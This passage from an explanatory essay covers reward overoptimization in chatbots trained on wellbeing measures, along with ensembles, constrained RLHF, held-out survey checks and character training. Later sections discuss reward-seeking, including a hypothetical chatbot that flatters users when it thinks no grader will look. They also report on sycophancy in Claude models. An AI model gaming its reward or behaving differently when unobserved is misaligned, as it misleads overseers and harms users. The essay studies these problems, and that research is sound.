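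Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. One policy chose doses very similar to those of the starting policy, but the small differences accumulated until typical blood sugar levels were far outside the healthy range. Patients' health improved over the starting policy when the researchers limited the change in how often patients reached each blood sugar level, but not when they limited the change in each dose. The researchers expect this distinction to matter for chatbots as companies train them on longer conversations. The equivalent for wellbeing would be to limit how much users' lives change, for instance in how often they see friends, but a developer can only do that by observing those lives.

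### Finding the peak

Each of these methods requires someone to choose a setting, whether β, *q*, a KL budget or an angle. They can't find the right value from the training score, because it usually keeps rising after the benefit has peaked. In the experiments above, researchers could find the peak because they had a stand-in for the true benefit that they could check at any time.

A developer could run a randomized trial to look for the point where further training starts to reduce wellbeing. It could save five versions of a model, from lightly to heavily trained, and randomly assign each user to one of them for a month. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in wellbeing between two versions would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in total. That is feasible for a large company, but the result would apply only to one measure and one training method. It might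 carry over to larger models, because Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though they compared only those two sizes.

The developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. On the best-of-*n* curve, any choice between 16 and 1,000 drafts gets at least 90% of the possible gain. Ruling out a position far past the peak, or a curve that falls from the start, is more important. Without a trial, a very small KL budget is a reasonable default if there is good evidence that, among ordinary replies, higher scores on the measure go with greater wellbeing.

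Optimizing a measure only lightly can still make a chatbot less helpful. In Han and colleagues' experiment with Meta's chatbot, even the model trained with less weight on predicted hearts scored below the baseline for helpfulness. The model trained with more weight on them was less helpful still, but a developer who tracked only hearts would have chosen it.

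## Combining several measures and holding some back

Because Han and colleagues tracked helpfulness as well as hearts, they could tell that their most heavily trained model had become less helpful. A developer could also train on several measures at once, so that a trick that raises one of them has less effect on the total. How well this works depends on whether the measures go wrong for different reasons and on how the developer combines them.

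### When errors average out

Suppose a developer averages *k* measures of wellbeing. Each has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

Adding measures shrinks the second term toward zero and leaves the first alone. Take the earlier chatbot that drafts 100 replies to someone who has just lost their job and sends the one with the highest score. If the true value of a reply and each measure's error both have a variance of 1, the results are:

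| Measures averaged | Winner's true value, independent errors (ρ = 0) | Winner's true value, correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

Questionnaires that a person fills in at one sitting probably have correlated errors. Being cheered up by the chatbot may lead someone to report more life satisfaction, less loneliness and a more useful chat. In the last row of the table, the winning reply scores 3.07 on average with correlated errors, and a third of that is error shared by every questionnaire.

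If each measure has an error variance of 1, averaging two measures with independent errors reduces it to 0.5. Averaging questionnaires whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can't reduce it below that, however many are used. So a developer who already has one questionnaire should look for a different kind of measure, such as whether a booking exists or whether the user contacted their sister.

Measures that look different can still share errors. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a different grader, most of the extra endorsement remained. Correlations between measures can also change during training. If flattery is rare at first, it adds little to the measured correlation between a user survey and an automated grader. But if both reward flattery, training makes it common, and the two measures then make the same errors.

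### Reward-model ensembles

A cheap way to get several scores is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests such ensembles in the kind of set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced, with a gold model as the truth. A developer can use the average of the scores, or be more cautious and use the lowest:

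| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Strange | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.8 |

The strange reply has a higher average score than the ordinary one because one model scores it far too high. Ranking replies by their lowest score instead fixes this. The flattering reply wins under either rule because all three models learned from raters who liked flattery.

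Ensembles can therefore help where the models disagree, which is most likely for replies unlike their training data. Even for those replies, the models may all be wrong in the same way. In the example where too much validation became harmful, every straight-line model fitted to ordinary replies would have kept predicting more benefit past the point where validation stopped helping.

### Weighted sums and limits

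The usual way to combine measures is to give each a weight and add them up, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In the earlier example, which subtracted *w* points from the rating per minute of daily use, the helpful policy (rated 8, with 20 minutes a day) beat both the flattering one (rated 10, with 30 minutes) and the cold one (rated 4, with 5 minutes) only within a narrow range of *w*.

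If users had rated the helpful policy 7.5, no value of *w* would have selected it, because it would have needed a *w* of at least 0.25 to beat the flattering policy and at most 0.23 to beat the cold one. A limit of 25 minutes per user selects the helpful policy with either rating, because it rules out the flattering policy and users rate the helpful one higher than the cold one. The choice of limit still matters, since a limit of 15 minutes would select the cold policy.

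It also matters whether the time limit applies to each user or to the average across users. Suppose the helpful policy has a rating of 7.5 and the average must not exceed 20 minutes. A chatbot that flattered 60% of its users and was cold to the other 40% could average exactly 20 minutes and a rating of 7.6, beating the helpful policy. It would meet the limit because some users' time above 20 minutes would be offset by other users' time below it.

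Zhang, Sun and colleagues avoided weighting in another way when training Echo-N1. Their empathy judge graded emotional conversations and their human-likeness judge graded casual chat, so a reply could not offset a poor score from one judge with a good score from the other. The drawback is that neither judge directly checks the quality the other measures.

### Holding each reward at its useful level

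*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that each reward is useful only up to a point. The team trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward compared its wording with the line a person had written. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. Human ratings were too expensive, so the team treated an average of other metrics of text quality and diversity as the true measure of quality.

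Training on either reward alone first raised the true score and then lowered it. A reward's proxy point is its value when the true score peaks. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points. This pair was found by fitting a surface to the results of all the runs.

Their best-performing method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point:

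minimize D(π ‖ π₀), subject to *r*ᵢ(π) = θᵢ for every reward *i*

Here D is the KL divergence, *r*ᵢ(π) is the policy's average score on reward *i*, and θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. Each reward also has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training keeps adjusting:

1. The current policy writes some replies, and the rewards score them.
2. If a reward is below its target, its weight goes up. With a target of 5, a score of 4 and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6.
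3. If the reward is above its target, the weight goes down, and it can become negative. Training then pushes that reward back down.
4. The policy updates on the newly weighted rewards, and the cycle repeats.

One variant only requires each reward to reach its target. A reward's weight then cannot fall below zero, so nothing pulls the reward back if it overshoots. The intent reward did overshoot, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the variant finished slightly behind.

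Both versions beat a weighted sum, even though the team used ten trial runs to pick the sum's weights, as many as it used to find the proxy points. The exact-target version also held up better than the weighted sum when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, while setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Another constrained method, which maximized both rewards while keeping them below their proxy points, did worse, probably because training became unstable.

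This is decent evidence for the principle, but it comes from one small model, two rewards and a ground truth built from other automatic metrics. The method also needs some access to the ground truth to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward from a language model, but still sets the target by comparing that reward with a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues found a way to search for the targets during a single run, but the range of sensible targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

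### Limits on reliance, warmth and usefulness

A wellbeing version could set a ceiling on emotional reliance and floors under warmth and usefulness. With invented scores from 0 to 10, it might look like this:

| Policy | Reliance (at most 3) | Warmth (at least 5) | Usefulness (at least 7) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 5 | Too much reliance, too little use |
| Cold | 1 | 2 | 7 | Too little warmth |
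| Friendly but evasive | 2 | 6 | 3 | Too little use |
| Warm and frank | 3 | 6 | 8 | Passes |

A cold chatbot lowers reliance but falls below the warmth floor. A flattering one gets no credit for warmth above 5, and it is penalized if it makes users more reliant or less able to solve their problem. The penalty for leaving users less able to solve their problem works only if usefulness is measured by something other than approval, such as whether the problem got solved, because people tend to rate flattering advice highly. The warmth floor is also needed to penalize coldness, because participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found cold models just as helpful as warm ones.

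The floors would have to apply separately to users who show signs of reliance. If 95% of users got replies with a warmth of 6 and the most attached 5% got replies with a warmth of 0, the average would still be 5.7, so the chatbot would pass while driving away the people the reliance limit was supposed to protect.

There may also be no policy that meets every limit. Anthropic had its Claude 4.5 models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, to see whether the new models would correct course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Yet in long simulated conversations, both models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the older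 Opus 4.1. On that test alone, the trade-off could look nearly solved, even though the two models differed widely on the first test.

This wellbeing version is only a sketch, and nobody knows what the three limits should be.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

A chatbot that meets all three limits may still get worse in ways they don't cover, as happens to the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model. Economists describe a similar problem with performance pay. A school that rewards teachers for test scores gets less of whatever the tests leave out, and economists often recommend keeping such bonuses small when important parts of a job can't be measured.

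Features of a chatbot's replies don't always compete for a budget, though, so an unmeasured one can also improve. What happens to it depends on its relationship to the reward. For a small training step of size η, the average level of any trait *T* changes by roughly

η × Cov(*T*, *r*)

where Cov is the covariance between the trait and the reward across the model's current replies. Biologists use a similar relation, the Price equation, for traits under natural selection.

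*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates in a small simulation that training can make a trait more or less common even when the trait has no effect on the reward. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality. The researchers gave some actions the trait and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same every time.

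For example, suppose half of a chatbot's replies solve the user's problem and half show the user how to solve it. Users rate the first kind 0.8 and the second 0.6. Training on these ratings with the usual KL penalty at β = 0.1 would cut the share of replies that teach from 50% to about 12%, even though nobody chose to discourage learning.

A developer can add a measure for each trait that turns out to matter, but the list will probably stay incomplete, partly because some effects fall on people outside the chat. Anderson and colleagues point out that training for the current user's satisfaction mostly misses these effects. They want constraints on harm to others and on disparities in whom the chatbot affirms or challenges. For example, if a user describes a quarrel with her sister, a constraint on harm to others would protect the sister.

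### A possible cost of using many graders

Adding measures may also affect how a model earns its reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

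An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple version of the argument. Let *p* be the probability that a model reasons about its reward in a given environment. Its expected reward is

*p* × (reward when it reasons this way) + (1 − *p*) × (reward when it doesn't)

Suppose that training covers twenty environments and that ordinary skills learned in one don't help in the others. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can still improve with practice in all twenty. In the model, the rarer this habit is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to prevail. This result depends on reward-seeking being an advantage on average and carrying over well between environments. The post warns against taking the details too seriously.

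Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to bad behavior. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because it thinks a grader would probably notice, so it behaves as intended for the wrong reason. A chatbot trained on wellbeing measures might similarly avoid flattery because it expects a grader to object, then flatter users when it thinks no grader will look.

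The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during a training run of OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

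No one has tested any of this with wellbeing graders, and using many graders isn't quite the same as varied training, because three measures that score every reply add up to a single reward in a single environment. The prediction applies more directly if a developer uses one rubric for grief, another for relationship advice and a third for crises, since guessing what each rubric rewards would then be useful in all three. This is reason enough to test such a model for reward-seeking, but not to avoid using several measures.

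### Measures held back as an alarm

A developer can also keep a measure out of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with adversarial prompts, safety tests, calibration checks and held-out human judgments. For wellbeing, a good held-out measure would be a survey some weeks after the chat, with a randomly assigned comparison group. The developer would use it only to stop a release if users of the new model did clearly worse.

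Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show how a second measure can reveal problems that the first misses. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in only 56% of scenarios, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the single-message results would have thought that Opus 4.1 had almost nothing left to fix. But both tests grade the model's replies, so neither can show how people fared afterward.

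A measure held back from training as an alarm is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training measure. A delayed survey can miss false beliefs that the chatbot has encouraged, so it should also ask about concrete events.

Repeated use also makes a held-out measure less reliable, even if no model is trained on it. Suppose a developer surveys 400 users of each of ten equally good models and releases the one with the best result. The winner will appear about 0.08 standard deviations better than average through luck alone. Larger surveys shrink that error, but they don't correct for some models eliciting higher answers without benefiting users more. Choosing the top scorer favors those models however many people respond. Picking the best of ten models is a form of best-of-*n* optimization, with the survey as its proxy.

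Retrying after a failure causes a similar problem. Suppose an update is harmful and each survey has a 10% chance of missing the harm. A developer who makes a trivial change and runs a new survey after every failure has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. To avoid this, the developer could require an explanation of the harm before any retry and count how often the survey has influenced a decision.

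Constrained training also uses held-out measures to set its limits, so they are no longer independent checks on the result. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, needed the true score to find their proxy points. A developer who used delayed surveys to set limits on reliance and warmth would need another measure to detect when training is going wrong, preferably one that the people choosing the limits never see.

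### Training, monitoring or describing a character

A developer could train the chatbot on wellbeing measures, use those measures only for monitoring, or train the chatbot to behave like a character described in writing.

Anderson and colleagues favor training on validated measures of wellbeing. They argue that tests of single chats miss harm that builds up slowly, and they cite families who described weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep. In one reported case, a user asked the chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but the chatbot continued the story the two had been building. Anderson and colleagues think that a model trained on turn-by-turn approval has no clear signal to stop at such a point, and monitoring alone wouldn't give it one. But people who want to train on a wellbeing measure have to explain how they will notice when it stops tracking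 wellbeing. To do that, they need a second measure that has different errors and is kept out of training.

The argument for using wellbeing measures only to monitor chatbots is that the measures stay informative for longer. But the chatbot still has to train on something, and if that is user approval, the developer is relying on monitoring to catch problems that training keeps producing. Supporters of monitoring therefore have to say what the training reward will be. They also have to say what developers will do when the measures show a problem, since choosing whichever fix improves the measures is a slow way of optimizing for them.

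Character training rewards a model for its conduct, such as telling people unwelcome facts kindly, rather than for how users feel or fare. Anthropic says its rewards for conversations about suicide and self-harm combine people's feedback on how Claude should act with data based on the company's own thinking about Claude's ideal character, and that in-house experts advise on them. A model can act in character whether or not the user is pleased, so it earns less reward by trying to influence the user's mood.

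However, this approach still relies on proxies. A grader has to judge whether each reply fits the description, and it can make mistakes, as the one in *Who's in Charge?* did. User approval can also influence training indirectly, through the human feedback or through decisions about the character. Anthropic reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 after finding that it could feel excessive to users. That may have been right, but how a reply feels is weak evidence about whether it helps. Supporters have to say who decides what the character is like, and what evidence about users' lives would persuade them to change it.
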